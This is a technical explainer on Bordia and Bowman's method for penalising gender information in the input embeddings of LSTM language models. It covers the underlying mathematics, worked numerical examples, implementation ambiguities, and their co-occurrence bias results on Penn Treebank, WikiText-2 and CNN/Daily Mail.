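# Penalising gender information in the word embeddings of LSTM language models

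## LSTM language models, word embeddings and the gender direction

A language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next in a text. It learns these probabilities from a large body of writing, so it picks up patterns of word use as well as grammar. If *doctor* appears near *he* more often than near *she*, the model will tend to favour *he* after *doctor*. Neural language models represent each word by a list of numbers, called its word embedding, and some of those numbers reflect whether the word appears mostly near male or female words. Bordia and Bowman (2019), in *Identifying and Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models*, proposed training a model with an extra penalty that discourages its embeddings from carrying this information.

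Their model was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the usual design for language modelling until transformers displaced it. In 2019 developers were still choosing between the two. In *Gmail Smart Compose*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2019) compare both for Google's Smart Compose, the Gmail feature that finishes a user's sentences. They report that a transformer predicted e-mail text better than an LSTM of similar size but took more than twice as long for each step, a serious drawback when 90% of suggestions had to arrive within 60 milliseconds. They also found gender bias in the suggestions. After a sentence about meeting an investor, the system offered "Did you want to meet him"; after the same sentence about a nurse, it offered "her". Google responded by dropping every suggestion that contained a gendered pronoun, which is workable in a mail program but not in a system that has to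 write whole sentences.

*A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (Stańczak and Augenstein, 2021) separates representational harms, such as stereotyped portrayals of a group, from allocational harms, in which people lose jobs or other opportunities. A keyboard that keeps offering *he* for doctors risks representational harm. *When Stereotypes GTG* (Baumler and Daumé, 2024) tested how much suggestions change what people write by having 414 participants write short stories on a simulated phone keyboard. Some participants had no word suggestions, and the rest had suggestions that either followed or opposed gender stereotypes. Anti-stereotypical suggestions led to more anti-stereotypical stories in some scenarios, but writers overrode these suggestions more often, and anti-stereotypical stories did not outnumber the others in any scenario. Repairing the model therefore removes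 only part of the bias in the finished text.

### From a word to a probability

An LSTM language model processes the unfinished sentence *The doctor said that* one word at a time. For *doctor*, it looks up a row in the input embedding matrix, a table with one row for each word in the vocabulary. Bordia and Bowman adopted the LSTM from *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (Merity, Keskar and Socher, 2017). In this model, each row holds 400 numbers, which pass into three LSTM layers with 1,150 units in the hidden layer.

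An LSTM layer carries two vectors from one word to the next, a memory cell *c* and a hidden state *h*. At word number *t* it updates them as follows, where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry:

c_t = f_t ⊙ c_(t−1) + i_t ⊙ c̃_t

h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(c_t)

The vector c̃_t is the candidate for new content, which the layer computes from its current input and previous hidden state. The other three vectors, f, i and o, are gates, which the layer computes from the same inputs and whose entries lie between 0 and 1. The forget gate f sets how much of the old memory stays, the input gate i sets how much new content enters, and the output gate o sets how much of the memory passes into the hidden state. Because memory persists, it can still hold information about *doctor* two words later, when the model has reached *that* and a pronoun is likely.

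The last layer's hidden state again has 400 numbers. To turn it into a prediction, the model compares it with a second vector for every word in the vocabulary, the output embedding v. The score of word w is the dot product v_w · h, which one gets by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up. A function called softmax then converts scores into probabilities:

P(w) = exp(v_w · h) / Σ_x exp(v_x · h)

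Suppose the vocabulary had only three words and the scores were 2 for *he*, 1 for *she* and 0 for *it*. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the probabilities come to 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The odds of *he* against *she* depend only on the gap between their scores:

P(he) / P(she) = exp((v_he − v_she) · h)

So the model's preference between the pronouns depends only on the hidden state's component along one direction, the difference between the pronouns' output embeddings. The input embedding of *doctor* affects that component only through the LSTM layers.

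Training compares each prediction with the word that follows. The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, which for next-word prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true next word (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *RNNs and LSTMs*). In the toy example, the loss is 0.41 if the text continues with *he* and 1.41 if it continues with *she*. Training then adjusts all the model's weights, including the embeddings, in small steps that lower the average loss.

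Perplexity expresses the same error on a more readable scale. Smith (2017) defines it as 2 raised to the average negative base-2 logarithm of the probabilities on unseen text. If a model gives three successive true words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the negative logarithms are 1, 2 and 3, their average is 2, and the perplexity is 4. The model does as well as someone guessing among four equally likely words each time. Merity and colleagues reached 57.3 on the Penn Treebank, a standard test collection with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, and 65.8 on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles about twice as large, both records at the time. On the Penn Treebank, leaving out a last round of fine-tuning raised perplexity by 1.5 points, and leaving out their main new technique raised it by 11.6.

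Perplexity does not measure fairness. Suppose a phrase is followed by *he* 80% of the time and by *she* 20% of the time. A model that predicts these probabilities has an average loss of 0.72 bits at that point, while a model that gives the two pronouns equal probability has a loss of 1 bit. Test text usually has the same gender patterns as the training text, so a small rise in perplexity may result from exactly the change one wanted. But such positions are a small part of any text, so a large rise suggests that the model's predictions have become worse elsewhere.

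### Weight tying and added penalties

The input and output matrices have the same shape, with one row for each word, so a model can use a single matrix for both, which is called weight tying. Press and Wolf (2016), in *Using the Output Embedding to Improve Language Models*, tested it on a large LSTM and cut the model from 66 to 51 million parameters, while perplexity on the Penn Treebank fell from 78.4 to 74.3. Merity and colleagues also tied their weights.

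Press and Wolf show from the update rules that, in an untied model, each training step changes only the current word's row in the input matrix but every row in the output matrix. A tied matrix should therefore resemble an output matrix more than an input matrix. In their large model, distances between words in the tied embeddings had a rank correlation of 0.77 with those in the untied output embeddings and 0.45 with those in the untied input embeddings. Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, found the same resemblance in transformers with a billion or more parameters, and note that many larger models now keep the matrices separate. In a tied model, changing the vector of *she* affects both how the network processes the word as input and how likely it is to predict it, whereas in an untied model a gender penalty on the input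 embeddings does not constrain the output vectors v_he and v_she.

Adding a penalty to a loss is an old technique, and its general name is regularisation. The training procedure minimises a sum:

total loss = cross-entropy loss + λ × penalty

The penalty can be any quantity that can be computed from the model and is worth keeping small. A number λ (lambda) weights the penalty. With a larger λ, training will accept worse predictions for the same reduction in the penalty. Press and Wolf, for example, inserted an extra matrix into a small tied LSTM and penalised the size of its entries with λ = 0.15. Perplexity rose from 36.4 to 53.5 on the training text but fell from 112.4 to 100.9 on unseen text, because the penalty kept the model from memorising. A gender penalty has a different purpose, so one can't count on a similar gain. Values of λ also can't be compared across different penalties, because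 the effect of λ = 0.5 depends on how large the penalised quantity is to begin with.

### Gender as a direction

Penalising gender information requires first locating it, and most of this literature does so with a method from Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*. They used word2vec embeddings that Google had already trained on news text, which represent each word as a vector of 300 numbers. The difference between two such vectors often represents a relation between the words. For example, subtracting *woman* from *man* gives nearly the same vector as subtracting *queen* from *king* or *homemaker* from *computer programmer*, hence the paper's title.

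A single word pair is an unreliable measure of gender. For example, *man* can also mean humankind or be a verb (*man the station*). Bolukbasi and colleagues computed the difference vector for each of ten defining pairs, including *she* and *he*, *daughter* and *son*, and *Mary* and *John*. They took the first principal component of these differences, the direction along which they vary most, as the gender direction, g. This component accounted for most of the variation, far more than any other. Keeping several components gives a gender subspace.

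The gender direction has only two poles, so a word can lie towards *she*, towards *he*, or between them, and the method can only place singular *they* somewhere on that line. This limit is common in the field. Stańczak and Augenstein surveyed 304 papers on gender bias and found that most treat gender as binary and work in English or another language with plentiful data.

A word's bias is the projection of its vector onto g, given by the dot product w · g, where w is the word's vector scaled to length 1. Bolukbasi and colleagues averaged the absolute value of this projection over 327 occupation words and got 0.08, which they took to show that many occupations have a substantial gender component. But two random directions in a space of 300 dimensions have an average absolute overlap of about 0.05, so 0.08 is less striking than it sounds. Human ratings provide better evidence. Ten American crowd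 workers rated each occupation for stereotype, and the ratings had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the occupations' positions between *she* and *he*. Those positions also agreed well (0.81) with the positions in embeddings that a different algorithm had produced from a different text collection, so the pattern isn't an accident of one data set.

Gender can also affect how neutral words relate to one another, which Bolukbasi and colleagues call indirect bias. In the news embeddings, *receptionist* is closer to *softball* than to *football*, although neither sport is part of the job. Bolukbasi and colleagues estimated how much of the similarity between two words disappears after removing the gender component from both. The share was 67 percent for *receptionist* and *softball*, but about zero for *pitcher* and *softball*, which are linked by the game itself.

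Their stronger remedy, hard debiasing, has two steps. The first neutralises every word that should have no gender by subtracting its vector's projection onto the gender direction, then rescaling the remainder to length 1.

w_new = (w − (w · g) g) / ‖w − (w · g) g‖

In two dimensions, with gender as the first, removing the gender component turns the vector (0.28, 0.96) into (0, 0.96), and rescaling it to unit length gives (0, 1). The second step equalises pairs such as *grandmother* and *grandfather*, so that they differ only along g and lie at the same distance on either side of the neutral words. *Babysit* is then equally close to both. Both steps require deciding which words are gendered by definition. The team chose 218 such words from a filtered vocabulary of 26,377, partly by hand, and trained a classifier to extend the list to the full three million; all other words counted as neutral.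 They admit that the choice is subjective. Equalising also has a drawback for language models in particular, because it can remove real differences in usage, such as the use of *grandfather*, but not *grandmother*, as a verb in *to grandfather a regulation*.

To test the result, the researchers had an algorithm generate 150 analogies of the form "*she* is to x as *he* is to y" and asked crowd workers to judge them. A majority of the ten judges found a gender stereotype in 19 percent of the analogies before debiasing and in 6 percent after hard debiasing. For the female counterpart of *doctor*, the original embeddings gave *nurse* and the altered ones *physician*. Scores on two word-similarity tests and one analogy test changed by no more than 0.4 points, so the vectors kept their general usefulness. However, much of the fall in stereotyped analogies is automatic, because the algorithm looks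 for pairs of words whose difference runs parallel to *she* minus *he*, and neutralising deletes almost exactly that component. Bordia and Bowman cite work by Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg in which neutral words kept nearly the same arrangement after debiasing, and a classifier could still detect gender information in it.

The softer version trades removal against fidelity to the original vectors. It looks for a matrix T, to be applied to every word vector, that minimises

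‖(TW)ᵀ(TW) − WᵀW‖² + λ ‖(TN)ᵀ(TB)‖²

Here W contains all the word vectors, N those of the neutral words, and B the gender subspace. The first term grows when the dot products between words drift from their original values, and the second when neutral words still overlap with the gender subspace. As λ becomes very large, the solution approaches full neutralising. Bolukbasi and colleagues used λ = 0.2 and found this version less effective against stereotyped analogies than the hard one. Both versions edit vectors that have already been trained, whereas a language model's vectors change at every step of training. Bordia and Bowman adapted the second term by adding a penalty on the projection of neutral words to the training loss.

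## Bordia and Bowman's penalty: how it is built

Soft debiasing works on finished vectors, so it needs a term that keeps them close to their original values. Bordia and Bowman could drop this term because their vectors are still being trained, and the cross-entropy loss already rises whenever a change to the vectors makes predictions worse. They kept only the term that penalises the neutral words' overlap with the gender subspace. Their short paper, presented at a student research workshop in June 2019, leaves several details open, some of which affect what the penalty can do.

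### The language model

The model is AWD-LSTM, Merity and colleagues' three-layer network with 400-dimensional embeddings and 1,150 hidden units. The "A" stands for averaged stochastic gradient descent. Once perplexity on held-out text stops improving, the training program starts averaging the weights over all later steps, and it returns that average instead of the final weights. "WD" stands for weight-dropped. The program sets a random half of the weights linking one hidden state to the next to zero, and keeps the same ones at zero for a whole stretch of text.

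Bordia and Bowman kept these layer sizes and the learning rate of 30, so each training step subtracts 30 times the gradient from the weights. They trained for 750 passes over the Penn Treebank and over WikiText-2. For the Penn Treebank's 10,000-word vocabulary, the input embedding matrix holds 4 million numbers, about a sixth of the 24 million parameters in Merity and colleagues' tied model. In Bordia and Bowman's reported results, the penalty applies only to this matrix.

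### From word pairs to a penalty

The method starts from lists of defining pairs, which Bordia and Bowman drew up separately for each of their three text collections. They kept a pair only if both words occur in the training text. The Penn Treebank list has 15 pairs, including *man* and *woman*, *actor* and *actress*, and *spokesman* and *spokeswoman*. The list for news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail has 28. The WikiText-2 list has more than forty, largely because that collection keeps capital letters, so *he* and *she* form one pair and *He* and *She* another. Every list pairs *her* with both *him* and *his*.

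For each pair, with vectors u and v, the program computes half the difference and stacks the results as rows of a matrix C:

c_i = (u_i − v_i) / 2

Half the difference between a pair's two vectors is the step from their midpoint to one of them. Bolukbasi and colleagues also measured each word from the mean of its set, and for sets of two words their formula gives exactly the matrix CᵀC. The two methods would therefore find the same directions from the same vectors. Halving shortens every row of C equally, so it does not change the directions.

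The next step is a singular value decomposition of C. It yields a set of perpendicular directions in embedding space, called right singular vectors, in order of how much of the rows' total squared length lies along each. The singular values σ record those amounts, so the share of the variation that the first k directions account for is

(σ₁² + … + σ_k²) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

Bordia and Bowman chose k so that the first k directions hold at least 50% of the variance, and used those directions as the columns of a matrix B, the gender subspace. They do not report the value of k, but a later study of pretrained embeddings suggests its likely size. In *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026) found that the first component of the pair differences held about 48% of the variance, the first five nearly 80%, and the first ten more than 93%. With figures like these, the 50%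 rule would select two directions. The variance may be less concentrated in the embeddings of an LSTM trained from scratch on much less text.

The vectors of the words that should be neutral form the rows of another matrix, N. Multiplying N by B gives each neutral word's coordinates in the gender subspace, and the penalty is λ times the sum of their squares:

L_B = λ‖NB‖² = λ Σ_w Σ_j (w · b_j)²

Here w runs over the neutral words and b_j over the columns of B. Squaring removes the sign of each projection, so a word that leans towards *she* can't cancel one that leans towards *he*. It also gives large projections disproportionate weight, so a word with a projection of 0.4 adds sixteen times as much to the penalty as a word with 0.1.

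Training then minimises the cross-entropy loss plus L_B. Bordia and Bowman update N and C at each iteration because every step changes the embeddings. Updating the subspace takes little compute because C has only a few dozen rows.

The embeddings have no gender direction at the start of training. Merity and colleagues start every embedding with random numbers between −0.1 and 0.1, so the differences between *he* and *she* or *man* and *woman* point in unrelated directions. With 15 random pairs in 400 dimensions, it would take six or seven directions to capture 50% of the variation. Bordia and Bowman do not specify whether the penalty is active from the first step. If it is, it starts by pushing neutral words out of arbitrary directions. This is probably harmless, since the vectors carry no information yet. The subspace becomes a gender subspace only as the model learns to use the defining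 words differently.

Bordia and Bowman are less clear about which words are neutral. They describe N as the embeddings of words that should "exhibit unbiased behavior" and give no list. N could naturally be read as covering every word outside the defining pairs. Qian, Muaz and colleagues later re-implemented the penalty in *Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models with a Gender-Equalizing Loss Function* (2019), and when they measured bias, they similarly counted all words as neutral except those in a list of 223 gender pairs. They also point out that some gendered words, such as *pregnant*, have no counterpart to pair with. If N does cover every word outside the defining pairs, the 15 pairs of the Penn Treebank list would be far too few. *Uncle*, *aunt* and *grandmother* are missing from it, and the penalty would push any of them that occur in the text towards neutrality along with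 *nurse* and *doctor*. The rule that both words of a pair must occur makes this worse, since a text with *stepfather* but no *stepmother* would leave *stepfather* among the neutral words.

The published lists also contain an oddity. All three put *wife* among the male words and *husband* among the female ones. In the WikiText-2 list the capitalised pair is the right way round, with *Husband* as male, while the lower-case pair is reversed. Bordia and Bowman's slides put *husband* with the male words, so the reversal looks like a slip. It doesn't affect the subspace. Reversing a pair turns its row c into −c, and the decomposition depends on the rows only through the sum

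CᵀC = Σ_i c_i c_iᵀ

in which the two minus signs cancel. The singular values and the directions in B come out the same. A method that found the gender direction by averaging the differences would not be so forgiving, because a reversed pair would partly cancel a correct one. The order also matters when counting how often a word occurs near male or female words, if the same lists serve for that.

### A worked example in two dimensions

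Suppose that embeddings have two numbers instead of 400, and that there are two defining pairs:

| Word | Vector | Half-difference of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| he | (1.0, 0.3) | |
| she | (−0.6, 0.3) | (0.8, 0) |
| man | (0.7, 0.9) | |
| woman | (−0.5, 0.9) | (0.6, 0) |

Both half-differences lie along the first axis, so the first singular vector accounts for 100% of the variation (a total squared length of 0.64 + 0.36 = 1), and B = (1, 0). Writing *woman* before *man* would change the second row to (−0.6, 0), whose squared length is still 0.36.

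Now take two neutral words, *nurse* at (−0.5, 0.4) and *doctor* at (0.3, 0.6). Their projections onto B are −0.5 and 0.3, so

‖NB‖² = (−0.5)² + 0.3² = 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34

With λ = 0.5, the penalty adds 0.17 to the loss.

Training needs the gradient, which gives the direction in which the penalty rises fastest. If B counts as a constant, the gradient with respect to N is

2λNBBᵀ

The product NBBᵀ contains, for each word, the part of its vector that lies in the gender subspace. With λ = 0.5, the factor 2λ is 1, so the gradient is (−0.5, 0) for *nurse* and (0.3, 0) for *doctor*. A step of size 0.1 subtracts a tenth of the gradient, which moves *nurse* to (−0.45, 0.4) and *doctor* to (0.27, 0.6). Their second coordinates don't change, and the penalised sum of squares falls from 0.34 to about 0.28.

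Each further step multiplies the projections by 0.9 again, so the penalty alone would bring them close to zero in a few dozen steps. In real training the cross-entropy loss acts at the same time. Suppose that predictions would improve if *nurse* moved further towards *she*, and that the gradient of the cross-entropy loss along the first axis is a constant 0.2. The two forces balance where

2λx + 0.2 = 0

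which gives x = −0.2 for λ = 0.5 and x = −0.1 for λ = 1. This balance is a simplification, because the cross-entropy gradient changes as the vectors move. It does show how the method differs from hard debiasing: a word keeps some gender component as long as that component helps prediction.

The formula resembles weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks all of a network's weights slightly at each training step. Bordia and Bowman's penalty shrinks only the neutral words' vectors, and only along k of their 400 directions.

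The penalty also uses raw projections. For Bolukbasi and colleagues' unit-length vectors, a projection equals the cosine between the word and the gender direction. Bordia and Bowman describe their aim as minimising this cosine similarity, but their formula does not rescale vectors to unit length. In the example, the step reduces the projection of *nurse* by 10%, but its cosine with the gender direction only changes from −0.78 to −0.75, because the vector also becomes shorter.

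### Input embeddings, output embeddings and weight tying

Bordia and Bowman tried the penalty on the input embeddings, on the output embeddings and on both. Penalising both raised perplexity far more than penalising either alone. They report bias measurements only for models with penalised input embeddings, and they do not give perplexities for the other two versions.

This comparison makes sense only if the model has two separate matrices. Merity and colleagues tied the two, and Bordia and Bowman adopted their design without saying whether they kept the tying. If they did, every version of the penalty acted on the same vectors. The sharp rise in perplexity doesn't quite settle whether the matrices were tied, because penalising both matrices of a tied model would count the same penalty twice. That is equivalent to doubling λ, which might also raise perplexity.

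Other evidence suggests that the input and output embeddings are separate matrices. Bordia and Bowman warn that the model may still learn bias in its output embeddings, which would make no sense if the penalty applied to those embeddings. The conclusions on their poster include the effect of debiasing the "encoder versus decoder embeddings", their names for the input and output embeddings. Their model without a penalty reached a perplexity of 62.56 on the Penn Treebank, against 58.8 for Merity and colleagues' tied model before its last round of fine-tuning. Using separate matrices could explain part of this gap, since Welch, Mihalcea and Kummerfeld (2020) found in *Improving Low Compute Language Modeling with In-Domain Embedding Initialisation* that tying lowered AWD-LSTM's perplexity when the embeddings started from random values. Different training settings could also produce such a gap,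 so separate matrices are likely but not certain.

Welch and colleagues' experiments also help explain why a penalty on the input embeddings might raise perplexity only slightly. They froze either the input or the output embedding matrix at its random starting values and trained the rest of the network. Perplexity on the Penn Treebank was about 82 with random input embeddings and 218 or more with random output embeddings, compared with 60 to 65 for the better configurations. Evidently the LSTM layers can work with a poor input matrix, as long as it gives different words different vectors, but can't make up for a poor output matrix. Removing a few directions from the input embeddings, as a penalty does, is a much milder restriction than freezing them. However, the same flexibility may let the layers recover gender information from what remains.

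The choice of matrix also determines which predictions the penalty can influence. After *The nurse said that*, the model uses the input embedding of *nurse* to predict the next word, and the penalty on that vector may weaken the preference for *she*. After *She works as a*, the probability of *nurse* depends on the hidden state and on the output embedding of *nurse*, which the penalty does not act on in an untied model. The hidden state comes partly from the input embedding of *she*, which is exempt from the penalty because *she* is a defining word. So a penalty on input embeddings acts directly on what follows an occupation word, and at most indirectly on which occupation follows a pronoun. Bordia and Bowman do not draw this distinction, but it follows from how an untied model computes its predictions.

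### Does the gradient pass through the decomposition?

The formula 2λNBBᵀ treats B as a constant, but B is computed from the vectors of *he*, *she* and the other defining words, which are also being trained. If the program holds B fixed during each step, only the neutral words receive a gradient from the penalty, and B changes when the program recomputes it afterwards. If the program differentiates through the singular value decomposition, the defining words receive a gradient from the penalty too.

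In the second version, the loss could fall because the gender subspace turns away from the neutral words, while *nurse* and *doctor* stay where they are. In the two-dimensional example, the best rotation of B lowers the sum of squares only from 0.34 to 0.338. In 400 dimensions, the neutral words may extend much less in some directions than in others, so rotating B could reduce the loss more. The defining words would then drift into the directions where the neutral words extend least, and a smaller penalty would no longer mean that the neutral words had lost gender information.

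Bordia and Bowman do not say which version they used, and their statement that N and C change at each iteration fits both. A fixed B avoids a numerical problem in PyTorch, the software library they used to write the model. According to its documentation, gradients through the singular vectors are finite only if no singular value is zero or repeated, and they become numerically unstable if two values are close together. In the toy example, the second singular value is zero. With random starting vectors, no direction stands out, so the singular values are nearly equal. Anyone re-implementing the method would therefore be wise to hold B constant within each step, which also gives the simple gradient above.

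### Why one λ has different effects on different collections

Merity and colleagues average the cross-entropy loss over all the words in a batch of text, whereas the penalty is summed over the rows of N without being averaged. Suppose N contains nearly the whole vocabulary. For random starting values between −0.1 and 0.1, the squared projection of a vector onto any one direction averages 0.0033, so ten thousand words contribute about 33 per gender direction. An untrained model with that vocabulary has a cross-entropy loss of about 9.2, the natural logarithm of 10,000. With λ = 1, the penalty would therefore start at more than three times the ordinary loss, even with only one direction in B. WikiText-2 has a vocabulary of over 30,000 words, so there the penalty would start at about 100 and the ordinary loss at about 10.3.

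The totals are only part of the explanation, because the penalty's pull on a single word, 2λ times its projection, does not depend on vocabulary size. The opposing pull, from the cross-entropy loss, depends on how often the word occurs. In an untied model, this loss changes a word's input vector only when the word occurs, whereas the penalty acts on every neutral word at every step. If each occurrence counts equally, a word that makes up one in 1,000 words of text will, on average, get a hundred times as much pull from the loss as a word that makes up one in 100,000. At the balance point in the earlier example, the rarer word would keep only a hundredth as much of its projection as the common one. Rare words should therefore lose nearly all of their gender component, while common ones keep more. A collection with a larger vocabulary has more rare words, so the same λ has a stronger effect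 there.

Dividing the penalty by the number of neutral words would make its total comparable across collections, though common and rare words would still lose different shares. Without this correction, λ = 0.5 has a different effect on the Penn Treebank than on WikiText-2, so a value that works well on one gives little guidance for the other. Qian and colleagues knew that results vary strongly with the coefficient and tuned it again for their own model.

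The learning rate creates another difficulty. With B fixed, one step of size η multiplies each projection by

1 − 2ηλ

In the worked example, with η = 0.1 and λ = 0.5, the factor was 0.9. With AWD-LSTM's learning rate of 30, the factor is 0.4 for λ = 0.01, which gives a quick but steady decline. For λ = 0.1 it is −5, so the step overshoots zero and leaves the word five times as far away on the other side. Above λ = 1/30, each step moves the word farther from zero. Of the six positive values that Bordia and Bowman report for the Penn Treebank (0.001, 0.01, 0.1, 0.5, 0.8 and 1), only the first two are below this threshold.

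Two features of Merity and colleagues' training procedure would limit the overshooting. They cap the length of the gradient at 0.25, which bounds the size of each step, and they average the weights over many steps, which would cancel much of the back-and-forth movement. But the model would also learn to predict words more slowly, because the cap applies to the whole gradient. For λ = 1 and the starting values above, the penalty's gradient would have a length of about 11.5, or 46 times the limit, and scaling it down would scale down the cross-entropy gradient by the same factor.

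Bordia and Bowman report that the model becomes unstable when λ is too large. On their poster, which includes values up to 100, they mark the upper part of the range as unstable. They do not investigate the cause. The overshooting is a plausible cause, but it depends on details they leave out, such as whether they kept the cap and exactly how the code scales the penalty. Lowering the learning rate for the penalty alone would test this explanation.

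### What the penalty does not constrain

A penalty of zero would mean that no neutral word has any component in B. The model could still contain information about gender, because B covers only about half of the variation between the defining words, and the other half can matter for a particular pair.

Suppose the half-difference is (0.8, 0.5) for *he* and *she*, and (0.8, −0.5) for *man* and *woman*. The first axis accounts for 72% of the variation, which is more than 50%, so B is again (1, 0). A neutral word at (0, −0.4) has no projection onto B and adds nothing to the penalty. Yet it leans in opposite directions for the two pairs, with a dot product 0.4 higher with *she* than with *he*, and 0.4 higher with *man* than with *woman*.

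Kresin and colleagues found a related pattern when they removed the leading components of the pair differences, one after another, from three sets of pretrained word vectors. Average projections onto the gender direction fell almost to zero after the first removal. They also used the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which compares how similar two groups of words, such as career words and family words, are to male and to female words. WEAT scores declined more slowly and sometimes rose again as more components were removed. Each removal also shifted the vectors further and changed more of the words' nearest neighbours. Raising Bordia and Bowman's threshold from 50% to 90% would thus remove more of the words' other meaning and might not eliminate the remaining associations. The comparison is limited because Kresin and colleagues edited finished vectors, whereas an LSTM can adapt its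 other weights while the penalty is acting.

The network could also get round the penalty by adapting the weights that act on the embeddings. Suppose training shrinks the gender component of *nurse* from −0.5 to −0.05. The first LSTM layer multiplies the input vector by its own weights, so if its weights for the gender direction became ten times larger, it would receive the same signal from *nurse* as before. The penalty would be a hundredth of its former size, although the network still treated *nurse* as female. The compensation would be inexact because the larger weights would also apply to *he* and *she*. The component of *he* would have an effect of 10 instead of 1, which could drive the layer's gates to their limits of 0 and 1 and spoil the predictions.

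The compensation would become exact if the vectors of *he* and *she* also shrank tenfold in that direction. These words are not in N, so the penalty does not prevent their vectors from shrinking, nor does it encourage this while B is held fixed. Recomputing B works against such a solution because, when the defining words differ less in one direction, other directions make up a larger share of their differences and replace it in B. Weight decay, which AWD-LSTM also uses, discourages the larger weights that the solution needs. Bordia and Bowman did not measure whether this compensation occurred in their models, for instance by checking whether the first layer's weights grew along the gender directions.

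## Bordia and Bowman's results on three text collections

Bordia and Bowman judged the penalty by the text their models generated. They counted how often each word in this text appeared near male and near female words, and compared these counts with those for the training text and for text from a model trained without the penalty. This test is demanding because a network that had learned to compensate for the penalty would still produce equally skewed text.

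### The word score

The score of a word w compares its frequency near female words (f) with its frequency near male words (m):

bias(w) = log( P(w|f) / P(w|m) )

P(w|f) is the share of w among all the words that appear near a female word, and P(w|m) is the same share for male words. A positive score means that w is relatively more common near female words, and a negative score means that it is relatively more common near male words. Bordia and Bowman score every word except gendered words and stop words (very common words such as *the* and *of*).

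Suppose that 20,000 words of a text stand near a female word and 40,000 near a male word, and that *nurse* occurs 12 times near female words and 4 times near male ones. *Nurse* then makes up 0.0006 of the words near female words and 0.0001 of those near male ones. The ratio of these shares is 6, and its natural logarithm, 1.79, is the word's score. The raw counts would give a ratio of 3 and a score of 1.10. Using shares corrects for this text mentioning men twice as often as women. Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, used the same log ratio on English Wikipedia and got 1.32 for *nurse*, which means the word is 3.7 times as frequent near female words as near male ones.

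The formula that Bordia and Bowman print for P has an extra factor:

P(w|g) = [c(w,g) / Σ_i c(w_i,g)] / [c(g) / Σ_i c(w_i)]

Here c(w,g) counts the occurrences of w near words of gender g, and c(g) counts those gendered words. The numerator is already the share from the example, so the denominator corrects for the more common gender a second time. In the example, this second correction would add log 2, or 0.69, to every score, and a word with equal shares would look female. Bordia and Bowman also say that *doctor* and *nurse* would both score zero if the window were infinitely wide. In a text with more male words, that is true only without the second correction. Their published averages suggest that the second correction had little effect. For bell-shaped scores centred on zero, the average absolute score is about 0.8 times the standard deviation, and in the three training texts it is 0.83,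 0.80 and 0.77 times.

Later users of the score have dropped the factor. The survey *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023) lists the simple version as the "Co-Occurrence Bias Score", and *Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gnadt, Thulke and colleagues, 2025) applies it to German text from eight large language models. Microsoft's *GenBit*, a toolkit for checking data sets, is also based mainly on Bordia and Bowman's ideas and extends them to words for non-binary and transgender people.

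### Two definitions of "near"

The first definition is a fixed window. A gendered word counts if it is within ten words of the target on either side, and each of the twenty positions has a weight of 5%. Bordia and Bowman tried several window sizes between 5 and 15. A small window picks up words that belong closely together, while a larger one picks up the topic of the passage.

The second definition, which they call infinite context, has no edge. The words next to the target have a weight of 5%, and each further step away multiplies the weight by 0.95:

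weight at distance d = 0.05 × 0.95^(d−1)

The weight halves about every 13 or 14 words. The nearest ten words on each side hold only 40% of the total weight, so most of the evidence comes from outside the fixed window. Bordia and Bowman expected this weighting to make the measure more stable.

The two windows also differ in how they handle words that never occur near one gender. If a word never occurs within ten words of a female word, P(w|f) is zero and the fixed-window score is undefined. This is probably why the paper's word tables have blank cells, since smoothing, the usual remedy for zero counts, appears in the poster only as future work. So the fixed window probably leaves out the most lopsided words, those that occur near only one gender. The decaying window gives nearly every word a score, because a female word a hundred places away still counts a little.

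### Three summaries of the scores

Bordia and Bowman condense the scores of a whole text into three numbers. The first, μ, is the average of the absolute scores, so that female and male skews can't cancel. The second, σ, is the standard deviation of the signed scores. The third, β, comes from fitting a straight line that predicts a word's score in the generated text from its score in the training text:

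bias_generated(w) = β × bias_training(w) + constant

With β = 0.4, two words whose training scores differ by 1 would differ by 0.4 on average in the generated text. A β above 1 would mean that the model exaggerates the skews it has learned, and a negative β would mean that it reverses them. Bordia and Bowman removed outliers before fitting the line. They recommend β over μ and σ because it compares the scores of individual words.

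### The experiment

Bordia and Bowman trained separate models on the Penn Treebank, WikiText-2 and news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. They kept only 1% of the sentences in the news articles. Qian and colleagues later took 5% of the Daily Mail collection, about 8.25 million words, so the 1% sample probably had around 1.65 million. Male words outnumber female words most in the Penn Treebank and least in the news articles.

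On the Penn Treebank and WikiText-2, Bordia and Bowman compared a model without the penalty (λ = 0) with six penalised ones, from λ = 0.001 to λ = 1. On the news articles, they reported results for four penalised models, from λ = 0.1 upwards. They generated text by giving each model 2,000 random starting points and sampling up to 500 more words after each one from the model's probabilities. This gave about a million words for each value of λ.

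The table gives the fixed-window results for the unpenalised model, for the λ with the lowest μ, and for λ = 1.

| Collection | Text | μ | σ | β | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | training text | 0.83 | 1.00 | | |
| | λ = 0 | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 62.56 |
| | λ = 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 62.83 |
| | λ = 1 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.38 | 62.63 |
| WikiText-2 | training text | 0.80 | 1.00 | | |
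| | λ = 0 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.29 | 67.67 |
| | λ = 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.20 | 67.78 |
| | λ = 1 | 0.74 | 0.92 | 0.27 | 69.56 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | training text | 0.72 | 0.94 | | |
| | λ = 0 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.22 | 118.01 |
| | λ = 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 116.19 |
| | λ = 1 | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.21 | 120.55 |

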